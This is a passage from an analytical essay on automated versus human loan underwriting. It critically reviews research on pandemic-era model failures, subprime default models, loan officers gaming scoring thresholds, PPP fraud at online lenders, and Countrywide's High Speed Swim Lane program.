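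People have an advantage in this situation, at least in principle. An underwriter who reads that restaurants have closed can act on it the same day, while a model can't reflect the closures until borrowers miss payments. It is harder to establish whether underwriters made better decisions in 2020.

### Car loans during the pandemic

Khoei (2025) begins *When Models Fail* by asking why many lenders still employ underwriters if software does so well. Capital One, CarMax and Ford Credit leave almost all of their auto lending to software, while Nissan's finance company approves more than half of its loans by hand. The case for software also extends to mortgages. Gao, Yi and Zhang (2024) studied a change in August 2016 that moved risky mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration toward algorithmic underwriting. According to Khoei's summary, more high-risk borrowers got credit and defaults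 did not rise.

Khoei argues that underwriters are worth their cost when conditions change. The test uses loans from two lenders. At Nissan, the share of loans approved automatically jumped at a credit score of 720, and at Volkswagen's finance company it jumped at 660 and 700. A borrower who scores 721 is hardly different from one who scores 719 but is more likely to get an automated decision, so comparing loans on either side of a cutoff comes close to a random experiment. Khoei used about 180,000 loans with scores within 20 points of a cutoff, made in the two years before and the two years after the pandemic began.

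Khoei found no significant difference in defaults between automated and manual decisions made before the pandemic. Among loans made afterward, automated approval raised the chance of default by 3.6 percentage points within 12 months, 9.1 within 24 months and 14.3 within 36 months, compared with manual approval. The gap narrowed when Khoei extended the data to three years after the pandemic's onset.

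The 14.3-point estimate can exceed the sample's overall 36-month default rate of 2.7% because it applies only to the few loans whose handling changed at a cutoff. After the pandemic began, crossing a cutoff raised the automated share by about 5.6 percentage points, or roughly one loan in eighteen. If loans just above the cutoff default half a point more often than they otherwise would, and these extra automated loans account for the whole difference, their default rate must have risen by 0.5 ÷ 0.056, or about 9 points. By the same arithmetic, the 14.3-point estimate corresponds to a difference of about 0.8 points across all the loans near the cutoff.

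The same division magnifies any error in the measured difference at the cutoff, so an error of a tenth of a point there becomes an error of almost two points in the final estimate. The 36-month estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 to 26 points, and the 12-month estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The finding of no difference before the pandemic is also imprecise. Its 36-month interval runs from about −11 to +15 points, so either side could have had a large advantage.

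Khoei's summary statistics show a more serious problem. Among loans made before the pandemic, 1.8% of those above the cutoffs defaulted within 24 months, as did 2.5% of those below, as expected given their lower credit scores. Over the whole period the rate was only 1.4%, so loans made after the pandemic began must have defaulted much less often, at about 0.5%.

When defaults fall that far, the gap between borrowers with higher and lower scores also shrinks, perhaps from 0.7 points to 0.2, even if software and people are as accurate as before. Khoei's equation allows defaults to depend on credit score, but it uses the same relationship for both periods, so the shrinking gap could appear as a decline in the software's performance. A shrinkage of 0.5 points divided by 0.056 is about 9 points, which is close to the 24-month estimate. This calculation is rough and doesn't prove that the effect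 is false, but it gives an ordinary explanation for most of it. Khoei could test that explanation by letting the relationship between score and default change after March 2020.

Khoei's second comparison, which covers 4.5 million loans, does let that relationship change. It compares fully automated lenders with lenders that use both methods, and the gaps are smaller. The 12-month default rate at the automated lenders rose by 1.2 percentage points relative to the mixed lenders, the 24-month rate by 1.9 and the 36-month rate by 2.6. But this comparison has a similar weakness. Before the pandemic, 2.5% of the mixed lenders' loans defaulted within 12 months, against 0.4% at the automated lenders. The rate across the whole sample then fell to about 0.5%. The mixed lenders' rate had much further to fall, so the automated lenders could look worse without having made worse decisions. Khoei's controls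 for income, credit score, vehicle and state should remove some of this difference, but probably not all.

Khoei also found that, among loans near the cutoffs, automated loans were larger relative to the car's value than manually approved ones after the pandemic began. Khoei attributes this to underwriters tightening their standards because they knew that stimulus payments and forbearance (permission to postpone payments) had inflated credit scores, and because they expected layoffs in certain industries. Underwriters may plausibly have used soft information in this way, but the data don't include their reasons. The estimated difference is also too large to take literally, at 57% of the car's value when the average loan was for 102% of it.

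Khoei attributes the later narrowing of the gap to lenders retraining their models on new repayment data. If so, the lenders corrected their errors, but it took a year or more. The gap would also narrow, though, if defaults returned to normal and the usual difference between high and low scores came back.

The study makes it plausible that software did worse than people in 2020. It doesn't show by how much, and it is much weaker evidence than the auto-loan experiment.

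### Why lenders couldn't switch back to people

A lender that distrusts its model in a crisis could send more applications to human underwriters. Khoei reports that mixed lenders did this, but that the automated share of their loans fell by only 2.6 percentage points. This figure is doubtful because the table labels it as a change at fully automated lenders. Across the industry, the automated share hardly changed between 2018 and 2022.

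Before the pandemic, mixed lenders automated about 76% of their loans and approved 24% by hand. Moving 2.6 of every 100 loans to the underwriters raises the number they approve by about 11%. Moving 10 would raise it by about 41%, and moving half of the automated loans would multiply it by more than two and a half. The more a lender has automated, the larger the percentage increase in work for its remaining underwriters when a given share of loans moves to them.

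Hiring more underwriters takes time. Khoei notes that new underwriters need long training to develop judgment, and that experienced ones still have to learn a lender's policies and its dealers. Recruiting and training were harder than usual during the pandemic, and fully automated lenders had no underwriters to send the loans to. A lender therefore has to decide well before a crisis how much human review it will be able to call on, and in quiet years the spare capacity looks like waste. This would be true even if underwriters' skills had not faded from lack of use.

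### Online lenders in March 2020

Lenders can also respond to an unreliable model by switching it off. *Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025) studies a platform that connects small businesses with online lenders. These lenders make decisions using hard information and statistical models. Applications more than doubled at their peak in March 2020, and the applicants' credit quality improved. But the lenders cut their offers to less than a tenth of their peak, and many left the platform.

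Before they stopped lending, these lenders hardly changed their terms. They offered a business heavily exposed to the pandemic nearly the same terms as one with little exposure, and they did not shift toward applicants with higher credit scores. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that the lenders kept using their old models until they recognized that the models no longer worked, and then stopped lending. Traditional banks, which often know their borrowers, continued to lend.

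The same three economists, Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, had previously explained the collapse differently. *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (2021, revised November 2022) attributed it mostly to a loss of funding and gave uncertainty about borrowers a more limited role. Online lenders have no deposits, so they borrow from banks and investors or sell their loans, and this money can disappear quickly when existing loans lose value.

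Much of the evidence is consistent both with lenders running out of money and with lenders losing faith in their models. The chance that an applicant would receive an offer fell from 48.2% to 14.4% during March, by similar proportions for strong and weak applicants. A typical lender continued at its February level and then suddenly stopped.

One test in the earlier version favors the funding explanation. It compared different lenders' decisions on the same application, which holds the borrower's risk constant. Cautious lenders kept making offers to businesses that lenders with looser standards had turned down. One would normally expect the opposite, but the result makes sense if lenders with riskier loans on their books ran out of money first. The test doesn't exclude the other explanation, since models built for riskier borrowers may also have become unreliable sooner. The contrast with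 banks doesn't settle the matter either, because banks had both better knowledge of their borrowers and a steady supply of deposits. The final abstract says only that the halt was "likely due to" the risk that the models were miscalibrated.

If the lenders' managers shut down their models because they saw that the models had stopped working, they detected the error within weeks, but they prevented wrongful approvals only by refusing everyone, including sound businesses that needed money to survive. If the money ran out, investors stopped the lending, and the lenders may not have detected any error. In both cases, the lenders seem to have had no way to keep lending under an adjusted standard, which an experienced underwriter might have offered them.

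### A model that overreacted

After 2020, some lenders built models that respond to economic change much faster, and these can fail in the opposite direction. Upstart, which runs a lending marketplace for more than 100 banks and credit unions, reported that 91% of the loans on its platform involved no human work by the company (Upstart, 2025). In the summer of 2025, its models detected signs of economic stress, approved fewer people and raised interest rates. The share of rate inquiries that ended in a loan fell from 23.9% in the second quarter to 20.6% in the third.

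The signs of stress soon faded. In Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), chief executive Dave Girouard said the model was "maybe overreacting", but that this was better than underreacting because the model had since reverted. Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, said that with hindsight the episode was "a bit of a false negative". Part of the cause was sampling error. Upstart's borrowers are a small sample of the American economy, so their repayments vary by chance, and the model mistook some of that variation for real stress. Gu said the company had since found ways to cut this error by about half.

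Investors were more worried. Upstart's shares fell 14.8%, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025), and an analyst at Jefferies found the explanation confusing because the rest of the market had not slowed. The damage doesn't appear to have lasted. By August 2026, lending was growing strongly and quarterly revenue was up 42% from a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Loan Originations Jump 50% as It Preps Bank Launch* (2026).

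In some respects this is a good example of error correction. Upstart noticed the problem within months, traced part of it to a specific cause, and changed the method for every later applicant. A lender whose hundreds of underwriters had all become too nervous would have struggled to do the same.

But the company did not correct decisions as the model made them. "We don't overrule the model," Girouard told analysts, just after saying that the model is always right. Overruling it might not have helped, since people are often bad at telling which of a model's decisions are wrong. Still, under this policy, applicants during those months depended entirely on the model correcting itself.

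The size of the error is also hard to measure. Upstart pointed out that its loans were performing exceptionally well, which would also happen if its model refused too many people and approved only the safest applicants. To count its wrongful refusals, Upstart would need to know whether the people it turned away would have repaid, which an index of economic conditions doesn't show.

### What an average leaves out

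If software approves fewer bad loans on average, the institution benefits because it has fewer to find, buy back and explain. Evidence from ordinary years suggests that an institution that chose people over software because it valued human judgment would have more defaults. In the auto-loan experiment, human underwriters also bent a rule to win business.

An average doesn't show when the errors happen, though. Suppose that software prevents 1.6 defaults per 100 loans in an ordinary year, as in the auto-loan experiment, and causes an extra 2.6 in a crisis year, the 36-month figure from Khoei's comparison of lenders. These numbers come from different lenders and the second may be too high, but they illustrate the tradeoff. Over time, software prevents more defaults than it causes unless more than 38% of years are crisis years. Few lenders would expect crises that often, so automating is the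 right choice on average. But the extra defaults all arrive in the same year, when every lender using a similar model has the same problem and nobody can hire underwriters.

A default rate also doesn't show which decisions were mistakes. At the auto lender, more than a fifth of the software's loans defaulted, and the lender still made money because it charged for the risk. A loan with a 22% chance of default may have been reasonable to make even if it then defaults. To learn from its errors, a lender has to separate bad luck from false information, poor judgment and bad rules. However accurate the model is, someone has to open the files and find out what happened.

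The comparisons also provide little evidence about verification. Freddie Mac's test measured how well people and software used the facts in a file, and the software did much better, but the test didn't measure which was better at noticing false facts. In December 2006, just before the mortgage failures began, Credit Slips warned that an automated recommendation is invalid if the underwriter enters wrong data, whether by ignoring red flags, skipping verification or committing fraud. It called the rise in mortgage fraud and sloppy underwriting a real concern.

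## What happens when people learn what the model checks?

A model that predicts loan defaults is trained on loans that people approved, and those people knew things that aren't in the model's data. If loan officers turned away applicants who were vague about their jobs, the remaining borrowers at each credit score were safer than the score alone would suggest. The fitted model therefore links each score to the lower default rate that the officers' screening helped produce. If the officers then find out that only the score counts and stop asking questions, borrowers with the same score will be riskier, and nothing in the files will show the change.

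Suppose that at one credit score, 4% of sound borrowers default and 20% of weak ones do. While officers screen applicants, 90 of every 100 loans go to sound borrowers and 10 to weak ones, so 5.6% default (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20%). A model fitted to those loans correctly predicts 5.6%. When screening stops, half the loans go to weak borrowers and 12% default, but the model still predicts 5.6%. An investor who buys 1,000 of the new loans expects 56 defaults and gets 120.

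Refitting the model helps, but slowly. The lender has to wait for the new loans to fail. If it then fits the model to equal numbers of old and new loans, the prediction rises only to 8.8%.

### Why a lender stops asking

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, trace this kind of breakdown to the sale of loans. The buyer sees only the reported numbers and pays the same price for loans with the same numbers. If a lender learns that Mr. Hale's restaurant opens only four days a week, it can refuse him and earn nothing, or approve him and sell his loan at the price of a sound one. Finding this out takes an officer's time, and the answer no longer affects what the lender earns.

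An earlier version of the paper, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), models this theoretically. The lender gets hard information for free, must pay for soft information, and sells a fixed share of its loans, chosen at random. If that share is low enough, the lender pays for soft information wherever the hard information leaves real doubt, but if it is high enough, the lender relies on hard information alone.

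Some invented numbers show why the share matters. Let each default cost $50,000. In the example above, screening prevents 6.4 defaults per 100 loans, which is worth $3,200 per loan to whoever holds them. Let screening cost $800 per loan. A lender that sells 30% of its loans keeps 70% of the benefit, or $2,240, so it goes on screening. A lender that sells 85% keeps $480 and stops. (This leaves out the profit on selling the weak loans, which makes stopping more attractive still.)

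Investors in the theoretical model expect lenders to stop screening, so they pay less for the loans. The change does surprise people who price loans with a regression fitted to the earlier period. Even a pattern that fits past data well may fail when people's incentives change, a problem economists call the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas.

### Subprime loans from 1997 to 2006

Lenders sold about 30% of new subprime loans to investors in 1997 and almost 85% in 2006. Rajan and colleagues use a database that covers most of these sold loans, and report results for first-time home purchases.

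In 1997, the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value explained about 3% of the variation in mortgage interest rates. Two borrowers with the same numbers often paid quite different rates, presumably because lenders knew other things about them. By 2006, the same two numbers explained almost 50%. Rates for borrowers with equal scores also converged, and did so faster at low scores, where a loan officer's knowledge should matter most.

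Rajan and colleagues then fit a default model, like one Standard & Poor's used to rate mortgage securities, to loans made from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later loans. The model predicted that about 6% of loans made in 2004 would default within two years, but 13.9% did. It underpredicted defaults by an average of 14.7 percentage points for 2005 loans and 25.5 for 2006 loans. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments. As a control, they used slightly older low-documentation loans (those with little or no proof of income) to predict defaults on ones made in 1999 and 2000. The average error was about zero, so the model did not fail merely because it was a year or two old.

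Falling house prices explain part of the shortfall. The economists refitted the model every year and added the actual later change in each state's house prices, which no forecaster could have known. Refitting alone had left an error of 8.3 points for 2005 loans and 15.1 for 2006 loans. Adding house prices reduced the error to 4.9 points for 2005 and 6.1 for 2006, so they account for less than half of the error left after refitting in 2005 and more than half in 2006. For loans made from 2001 to 2004, while prices were still rising, adding them made little difference.

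The weakness of this evidence is that nobody can observe the soft information, so Rajan and colleagues infer from interest rates and defaults that lenders stopped collecting it. They also lack figures on how much each lender sold, so they rely on a market-wide trend, and much else changed in subprime lending over those years. They have a good answer to one rival explanation, that cheaper funding simply led lenders to take more risk. If that were true, lenders should have charged riskier borrowers more, and rates at each score would have spread out, but they did not.

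Kiefer and Mayock (2020) conclude in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* that private loan sales can't be the general explanation for default models' bad predictions, because the models also predicted badly after 2008, when private investors had almost stopped buying new mortgage securities. This is the research on unstable default models that RegReport summarized, and it covers loans made between 2004 and 2016.

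Models also fail for reasons other than a loss of screening, as the pandemic suggests, and a model can fail for both kinds of reason at once. A change in the economy can make a model too pessimistic or too optimistic, but a loss of screening should always make it too optimistic, mostly about borrowers whose numbers already look weak. The subprime errors fit this second pattern. From 2003 onward, they were also larger for low-documentation loans than for fully documented ones, although both kinds of borrower lived largely in the same ZIP codes and faced the same local house prices.

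The institutions that relied on these models were slow to notice the errors. Rajan and colleagues found that the share of a mortgage security held by junior investors, who take the first losses, was hardly larger for the pools of loans where a model's errors turned out to be largest. Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on no-documentation loans by about 60% in November 2007, months after the top-rated securities had begun to lose value. More historical data would not have helped, because it would have added loans from the years when loan officers still screened borrowers.

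Little of this depended on lenders automating their own decisions. Underwriters still read many of the weaker subprime applications themselves. It was enough that somebody further along the chain set the price with a model and that lenders knew the model's inputs.

### The dispute over 620

A cleaner test would compare nearly identical borrowers whose loans differ only in how easily the lender can sell them. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, argued that such a comparison was possible around a credit score of 620. In their account, investors preferred loans at or above that score, so a lender had a better chance of selling the loan of a borrower who scored 621 than of one who scored 619, and less reason to look closely at the borrower with 621.

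In the working-paper version, Keys and colleagues examined more than a million subprime home purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. Among low-documentation loans, investors held about twice as many with credit scores just above 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 defaulted more often, by between half a percentage point and one percentage point on an average of 5%, although they should have been very slightly safer. Among fully documented loans, the number of loans jumped similarly at 600, but defaults did not. That makes sense if loan officers' questions matter less when the file already contains proof of income and savings.

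Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, reply that the line at 620 began as an instruction to lenders about how carefully to check. In 1995 Freddie Mac asked lenders for a basic review of borrowers above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. Fannie Mae issued similar guidance in 1997. Both companies also coded these cutoffs into their underwriting software, so a borrower at 620 was more likely than one at 619 to be approved automatically instead of being reviewed by a human underwriter. This difference in screening would make defaults jump at 620 even if lenders kept every loan.

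In the 2011 version of their paper, Bubb and Kaufman test this with data that include the loans lenders kept. Among loans made from 2003 to 2007 within Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's size limits, they find that the default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at a credit score of 620, from 23.2%. The share of loans that lenders sold fell by 0.6 points there, whereas the loan-sale theory predicts a rise. Among larger loans, the share sold rose by 2 points from about 81%, which would change lenders' incentives only slightly.

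Keys and colleagues objected that their critics had mixed two markets, one for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might buy and one for loans that only private investors would. Bubb and Kaufman (2011) replied in a companion paper that the markets overlapped, since at least 18% of the loans in their main sample had belonged to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac at one time and to private investors at another. Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, used data on sold and kept loans and again found an effect in low-documentation subprime lending, through the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them. Bubb and Kaufman think low-documentation loans are a biased sample, because asking for fewer documents is itself a way of screening less, and lenders did this more often just above 620.

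The two sides also disagree about laws against predatory lending in Georgia and New Jersey. Keys and colleagues report that the jump in the number of loans shrank while the laws were strictly in force and returned after repeal. They attribute this to loans becoming harder and then easier to sell. Bubb and Kaufman point out that the laws restricted risky lending directly, and they find no effect on the share of loans sold.

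Bubb and Kaufman have the better case about the 620 cutoff. If the screening rule changes at 620, comparing loans just above and below that score can't isolate the effect of loan sales. That effect remains an open question, and the broader evidence from default models is still relevant.

If their account is right and defaults jump because lenders don't look as closely at borrowers above the line, the closer look was preventing about three defaults in every hundred loans. Skipping it may still have been sensible. Suppose a check costs 1% of the loan and exposes one in five of the borrowers who would otherwise default and repay nothing. It pays for itself only where more than 5% of borrowers would default, so a lender does better to skip it for safer borrowers.

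This reasoning assumes that people don't respond to the cutoff. That is fair for credit scores, because a borrower usually needs months to raise one, but less so for an income figure on a form, which takes seconds to change.

### Trying again until the system approves

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) draws on an unusually complete record of staff doing this at a large European bank. The bank decided on consumer loans using hard information alone. The loan officer typed in the applicant's details, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The officer could not override the system when it rejected an applicant rated worse than the cutoff, but could change the details and resubmit them.

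On May 4, 2009, an officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900. The rating was 12, one step short of the cutoff of 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which produced an 11. The officer then rejected the application manually and corrected the debts to €19,000, but the rating failed again. The officer then changed the debts back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

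Officers ran 442,255 of these scoring trials on 242,011 applications. Many of the repeat trials were surely honest, since people mistype numbers and customers remember another account. To separate corrections from manipulation, Berg and colleagues compared trials before and after January 2009, when the bank tightened its cutoff from 14 to 11 but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. Before the change, applications that first scored 15, and so just missed the cutoff, averaged 3.23 trials, against 2.09 for those that first scored 14. Afterward the jump moved to the new cutoff, which would not have happened if officers were only correcting typing mistakes. Applications that first scored 12 now averaged 2.76 trials, against 1.93 for those that first scored 11.

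The loans that officers pushed over the cutoff also defaulted more often. Among loans that finished exactly at the new cutoff, 10.1% of those with more than two trials defaulted within a year, compared with 7.8% of the others. Away from the cutoff, extra trials made no significant difference. Defaults were more common when the trials came in quick succession and when the officer had reduced the customer's debts or costs. Officers need a document to support added income, but they can remove a debt by leaving it out. The first rating helped to predict default but the change in rating didn't, which suggests that the later entries weren't corrections.

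The bank could have found all this out itself. Its official records kept only the last trial, but one risk management system had archived every attempt. The risk managers had rarely used it, and most officers didn't know it existed. The bank did check a random sample of files afterward, but a reviewer who compares a pay slip with the recorded income won't notice an omitted debt. The published version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), estimates that the officers' incentives cut the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

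When software answers instantly and keeps no record of earlier attempts, people can easily find its threshold. Suppose Mr. Hale really earns $7,000 a month and his officer knows that $9,000 would pass. By trying the midpoint of the remaining range each time, the officer can find the lowest acceptable income to within $125 in four attempts. An underwriter who received the same application four times in an afternoon, with a different salary each time, would ask about the changes.

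Some mortgage staff taught others how to get loans past automated underwriting. In 2008 The Oregonian published a memo titled "Zippy Cheats & Tricks", which a Chase employee had sent to mortgage brokers about Zippy, the bank's own underwriting system. If a broker didn't get the result they wanted, the memo advised resubmitting the loan with slightly higher income, $500 at a time. It also advised listing money that relatives had given the borrower as ordinary savings. Chase said this was not its policy. The memo doesn't show how many brokers followed the advice.

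When Ameriquest, a large subprime lender, automated its loan processing, it removed some of the checks that would have caught a false figure. The new system cut more than half of the 50 steps, including some that confirmed the borrower's salary, according to CIO Insight's *Ameriquest* (2005). Former loan officers alleged that colleagues took advantage of the missing checks to push through borrowers who didn't qualify, often at inflated fees. Ameriquest denied wrongdoing. Removing the checks was a design choice that the software didn't require. Countrywide later went further and took underwriters out of much of its process.

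### Pay, loan sales and software

Volume-based pay does damage even without software. In 2005 a large American bank switched about half of the small-business loan officers in its New England division from a fixed salary to pay based on the volume of loans they made. These officers interviewed applicants and had wide discretion. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2013) found that the switch raised approvals by 31%, loan size by 15% and defaults by 28%, or 1.2 percentage points. The bank did not assign officers to the new pay scheme at random, but the two groups received very similar applications and had made similar decisions the year before.

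The officers on volume pay also gave their applicants better risk ratings, and those ratings were no use in predicting who would default. The soft information became unreliable, much as the hard information did at the European bank. If a lender keeps human judgment but pays its officers for volume, their judgment will favor approval.

Scoring software can also make people work harder. In *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, Paravisini and Schoar (2015) ran a randomized trial at a bank, giving credit scores to the committees that decided on small-business loans. The committees put in more effort and got through more work, even when they only expected to receive a score, and lending became more profitable. People still made the decisions in that trial, so the results suggest only that scoring by itself doesn't make staff careless.

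Most of the motive for letting weak borrowers through therefore came from pay and loan sales, but automation changed how people acted on it. At the European bank, officers who could no longer argue for a doubtful applicant falsified the inputs instead. This makes errors harder to correct than overriding the model would, because an override leaves a record of the disagreement that a reviewer can examine later. When an officer falsifies an applicant's debts, the file looks clean and the bank will use the false entry to fit its next model.

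None of the studies here that found extra defaults compares the same staff under the same pay with and without software, so we can't tell from them how many of those defaults each cause produced. The causes also reinforced one another. Bhidé (2017) argues that limiting the information lenders use makes it possible to sell loans on a large scale. Lenders who wanted to sell loans had a reason to standardize them, and standardized loans were also easier to automate.

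### The Paycheck Protection Program

In 2020 and 2021 the US government lent about $800 billion to small businesses so they could keep paying their staff during the pandemic. Private lenders took the applications and earned a fee on each loan. The Small Business Administration (SBA) guaranteed the loans in full and forgave them if the borrower spent the money as intended. Under the basic formula, a business could borrow two and a half times its average monthly payroll, counting no more than $100,000 a year per person. A one-person business could therefore get at most $20,833, and anyone could work out what income to claim to get it.

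Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, flagged PPP loans as suspicious if the business was unregistered, shared a home address with other businesses, reported improbably high pay per employee, or gave job numbers that contradicted what it had told another relief program. These signs were much more common at certain online lenders than at traditional banks. Suspicious lending by online lenders in 2021 was four times its level at the start of the program.

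A flag doesn't prove fraud, because a cleaner who works alone from home may have a real business and no registration. Online lenders also served many very small firms that banks had neglected. But the researchers checked their flags against seven other measures, which pointed to the same lenders.

A staff report from a House subcommittee on the government's pandemic response, *"We Are Not the Fraud Police"* (2022), was harsher. It concluded that several financial technology companies had taken large fees from the program while doing little to stop obvious fraud. It quoted an internal message from Kabbage, an online lender, noting that the risk belonged to the SBA, not the company.

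The lenders argued, with some justification, that the rules allowed light checks and the emergency required them. In April 2020 the SBA told lenders they could rely on borrowers' own certifications, and it promised not to penalize lenders for borrowers' false statements. Congress wanted the money out fast, and the first $349 billion ran out in thirteen days. If a lender had spent a month verifying each payroll, sound businesses would have closed while they waited.

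The defense explains why checks were light everywhere, but not why some lenders had so many more suspicious loans than others, since banks worked under the same rules, guarantee and fees. Banks often lent to existing customers whose accounts already showed wages going out each month, which gave them a check that a web form lacked. The problem was also concentrated in certain online lenders, which makes it hard to blame automation itself. Those lenders chose how much to check and had little to gain from checking more.

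Changes in lenders' fees made their incentives worse. In 2020, a lender earned 5% on a small loan, or about $1,040 on a loan of $20,833. Congress raised the fee on the smallest new loans in 2021 to encourage lending to tiny businesses, so a lender then earned $2,500 on a loan of that size. Suspicious lending grew over the same period, although people had also had a year to learn what the forms required.

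The government had a second chance to catch false claims when borrowers applied for loan forgiveness, but Griffin and colleagues found that it forgave suspicious loans at about the same rate as the rest. Borrowers with loans of up to $150,000 could eventually apply on a one-page form without attaching payroll records, so the second check, like the first, relied mostly on the borrower's word.

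## Why do institutions leave known errors uncorrected?

An institution can find its errors, count them and report them to the people in charge, and still leave them uncorrected. In late 2007 and early 2008, reviewers at Countrywide repeatedly told managers that a large share of one division's new loans had serious defects, and the company kept selling those loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The fact that software had approved the loans is not enough to explain this, because in the same period investment banks bought loans that human reviewers had failed, and the rating agency Moody's kept ratings that it knew came from a faulty model.

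### The High Speed Swim Lane

Countrywide's Full Spectrum Lending division made subprime loans until that market collapsed in 2007. Countrywide then turned the division into a prime lender to sell more loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which were tightening their rules. In August 2007 the president of Countrywide Home Loans wrote to all employees that success depended on "rigorous underwriting discipline". That month the division launched a faster way of processing loans, called the High Speed Swim Lane, or "Hustle".

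The fullest account of how Countrywide changed its loan approval process is *Brief for Plaintiff-Appellee* (Bharara, Armand and colleagues, 2015), by the government's lawyers, who later sued over the change. In the old process, a clerk typed the borrower's details into CLUES, the underwriting software Countrywide had used since 1993. If CLUES returned "Accept", an underwriter checked the typed data, made sure the borrower had met any conditions on the approval, and cleared the loan to close. In the new process, the clerk who had typed the data also checked it, cleared the conditions and approved the closing.

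The software did the same job in both versions, but the clerk who typed in a figure, such as $9,000 for Mr. Hale's monthly income, now also decided whether it was right. A clerk who misreads a pay stub while typing will probably misread it again while checking.

The division called these clerks loan specialists and gave them underwriting authority without the basic training that underwriters received. Months after the launch, one manager wrote that training in how to underwrite a file was "still forthcoming". When the division began training specialists to review files, too few could pass, so it relaxed the requirements. It also extended the process to riskier loans, including stated-income loans. Borrowers give no proof of income for these loans, so someone has to judge whether the income they state is plausible for their job.

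Pay changed at the same time. Specialists whose files scored badly for quality used to lose money, but Rebecca Mairone, the division's chief operating officer, suspended that penalty. From August 1, 2007, the division paid bonuses for speed and for the number of loans funded, with a target of 30 loans per specialist per month. It later cut base pay, so specialists depended more on the bonuses.

Some employees had seen a similar arrangement go wrong. Another group that Mairone led had given its loan processors quotas and let them clear loans to close. According to Bharara and colleagues, managers there sometimes kept processors from going home until they had approved a loan, and employees complained that the pressure drove some of them to clear conditions fraudulently. The new process used many of the same people.

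### What the reviewers reported

Two groups of reviewers examined the loans. The division's quality assurance staff reviewed them before funding, while there was still time to correct mistakes, and a separate corporate department carried out quality control after funding. A "high risk" rating from the quality assurance staff meant that the file had serious problems that could make the loan ineligible for sale if nobody fixed them.

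Rakoff, the trial judge, listed the results in the *Memorandum Order* (2015) that upheld the jury's verdict. During the pilot, quality assurance staff rated 41% of the loans high risk, and Mairone pushed to expand the program anyway. After the full rollout, the share rose above 80%. Staff corrected only 5% of the errors behind these ratings before the loans were funded.

According to Bharara and colleagues, the pilot's results did not stop the expansion because the division was testing only speed and the number of loans funded. The pilot succeeded by those measures. It also produced data on quality, but nobody had decided in advance what defect rate would count as failure.

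By November the division was missing its sales targets. Its chief credit officer, Cliff Kitashima, said he had asked the two review groups to help develop corrective measures. Greg Lumsden, the division's president, replied that if the division did not fund the budgeted volume, "we will not have to worry about QC and QA." On November 29, with both men's approval, Mairone ordered that quality reports go only to her and that reviewers stop telling loan specialists about their errors. She also suspended the on-site reviews that coached specialists, dropped the mandatory checklists that guided them through underwriting tasks, and extended the suspension of pay penalties.

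These orders did more damage than removing one more check would have. The reviewers could still find errors, but they could report them to almost no one. A specialist who kept omitting the same debt would no longer hear about it, and a manager elsewhere who might have objected would no longer see the totals.

Corporate quality control first reviewed a significant number of these loans in the first quarter of 2008. It rated about 30% of the loans sold by Mairone's division "severely unsatisfactory", meaning ineligible for sale to investors such as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Countrywide's own standard was 4%. The 30% figure included some loans from outside the new process, but in February an internal review traced the decline in quality to the changes Mairone had made.

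Lumsden responded by contesting the findings. In March he told Edward O'Donnell, an executive who had been warning about the program and later sued the company, to put more effort into rebutting them. The division set up contests, including one called the "Poker Run", that rewarded employees for getting findings overturned. Rakoff recounts that Mairone also told O'Donnell to remove the quality results from a presentation to senior Countrywide executives.

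Countrywide had a duty to report defective loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. According to Bharara and colleagues, it knew that thousands of the loans made this way were defective and reported six. It closed the program in May 2008.

### How bad were the loans?

For the trial, the government's experts took a random sample of the 28,882 loans they attributed to the program. An underwriter reviewed 526 of them, and the experts concluded that 42.8% of the loans were materially defective. That implies about 12,400 defective loans, fewer than the "tens of thousands" the government's lawyers mention elsewhere in their brief.

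The defendants argued that the early reviews measured compliance with procedure, not loan quality. A file can break an internal rule and still describe a borrower who will repay. Rakoff rejected this argument. A Freddie Mac employee had testified that underwriting errors affect loan quality, and Mairone had admitted that some of the findings, such as those on appraisals, concerned loan quality.

The defendants could reasonably say that the early reports exaggerated the problem, but this doesn't help them much. If more than 80% of loans were flagged as high risk and about 43% turned out to be materially defective, nearly half of the warnings may have concerned acceptable loans. Even half the reported rate would have been about ten times Countrywide's standard, and Countrywide could have found out which warnings mattered by examining them before it funded the loans.

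The later figures are also in dispute. Strassberg, Harrington and colleagues (2015), in *Reply Brief of Defendants-Appellants Bank of America, N.A*, argue for the banks that the 30% was a preliminary result from a small subset of loans, and that the final rate was 9.8% for that quarter and ranged from 4.4% to 9.8% over the whole program. They stress that the corporate reviewers were independent, earned nothing from the contests and made the final decisions.

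Even honest reviewers can end up with a misleading defect rate if people challenge only one kind of mistake. Suppose 20 of 100 loans are defective. The reviewers fail 15 of these, miss the other 5, and wrongly fail 5 good loans, so they report the correct total of 20. If employees then contest every failure and get the 5 good loans passed, the reported rate drops to 15%, even though each correction was right. The 5 defective loans that had passed stay uncounted because nobody earned a bonus for finding them. One-sided challenges may explain some of the fall from 30% to 9.8%, and so may new documents that cured real gaps in the files.

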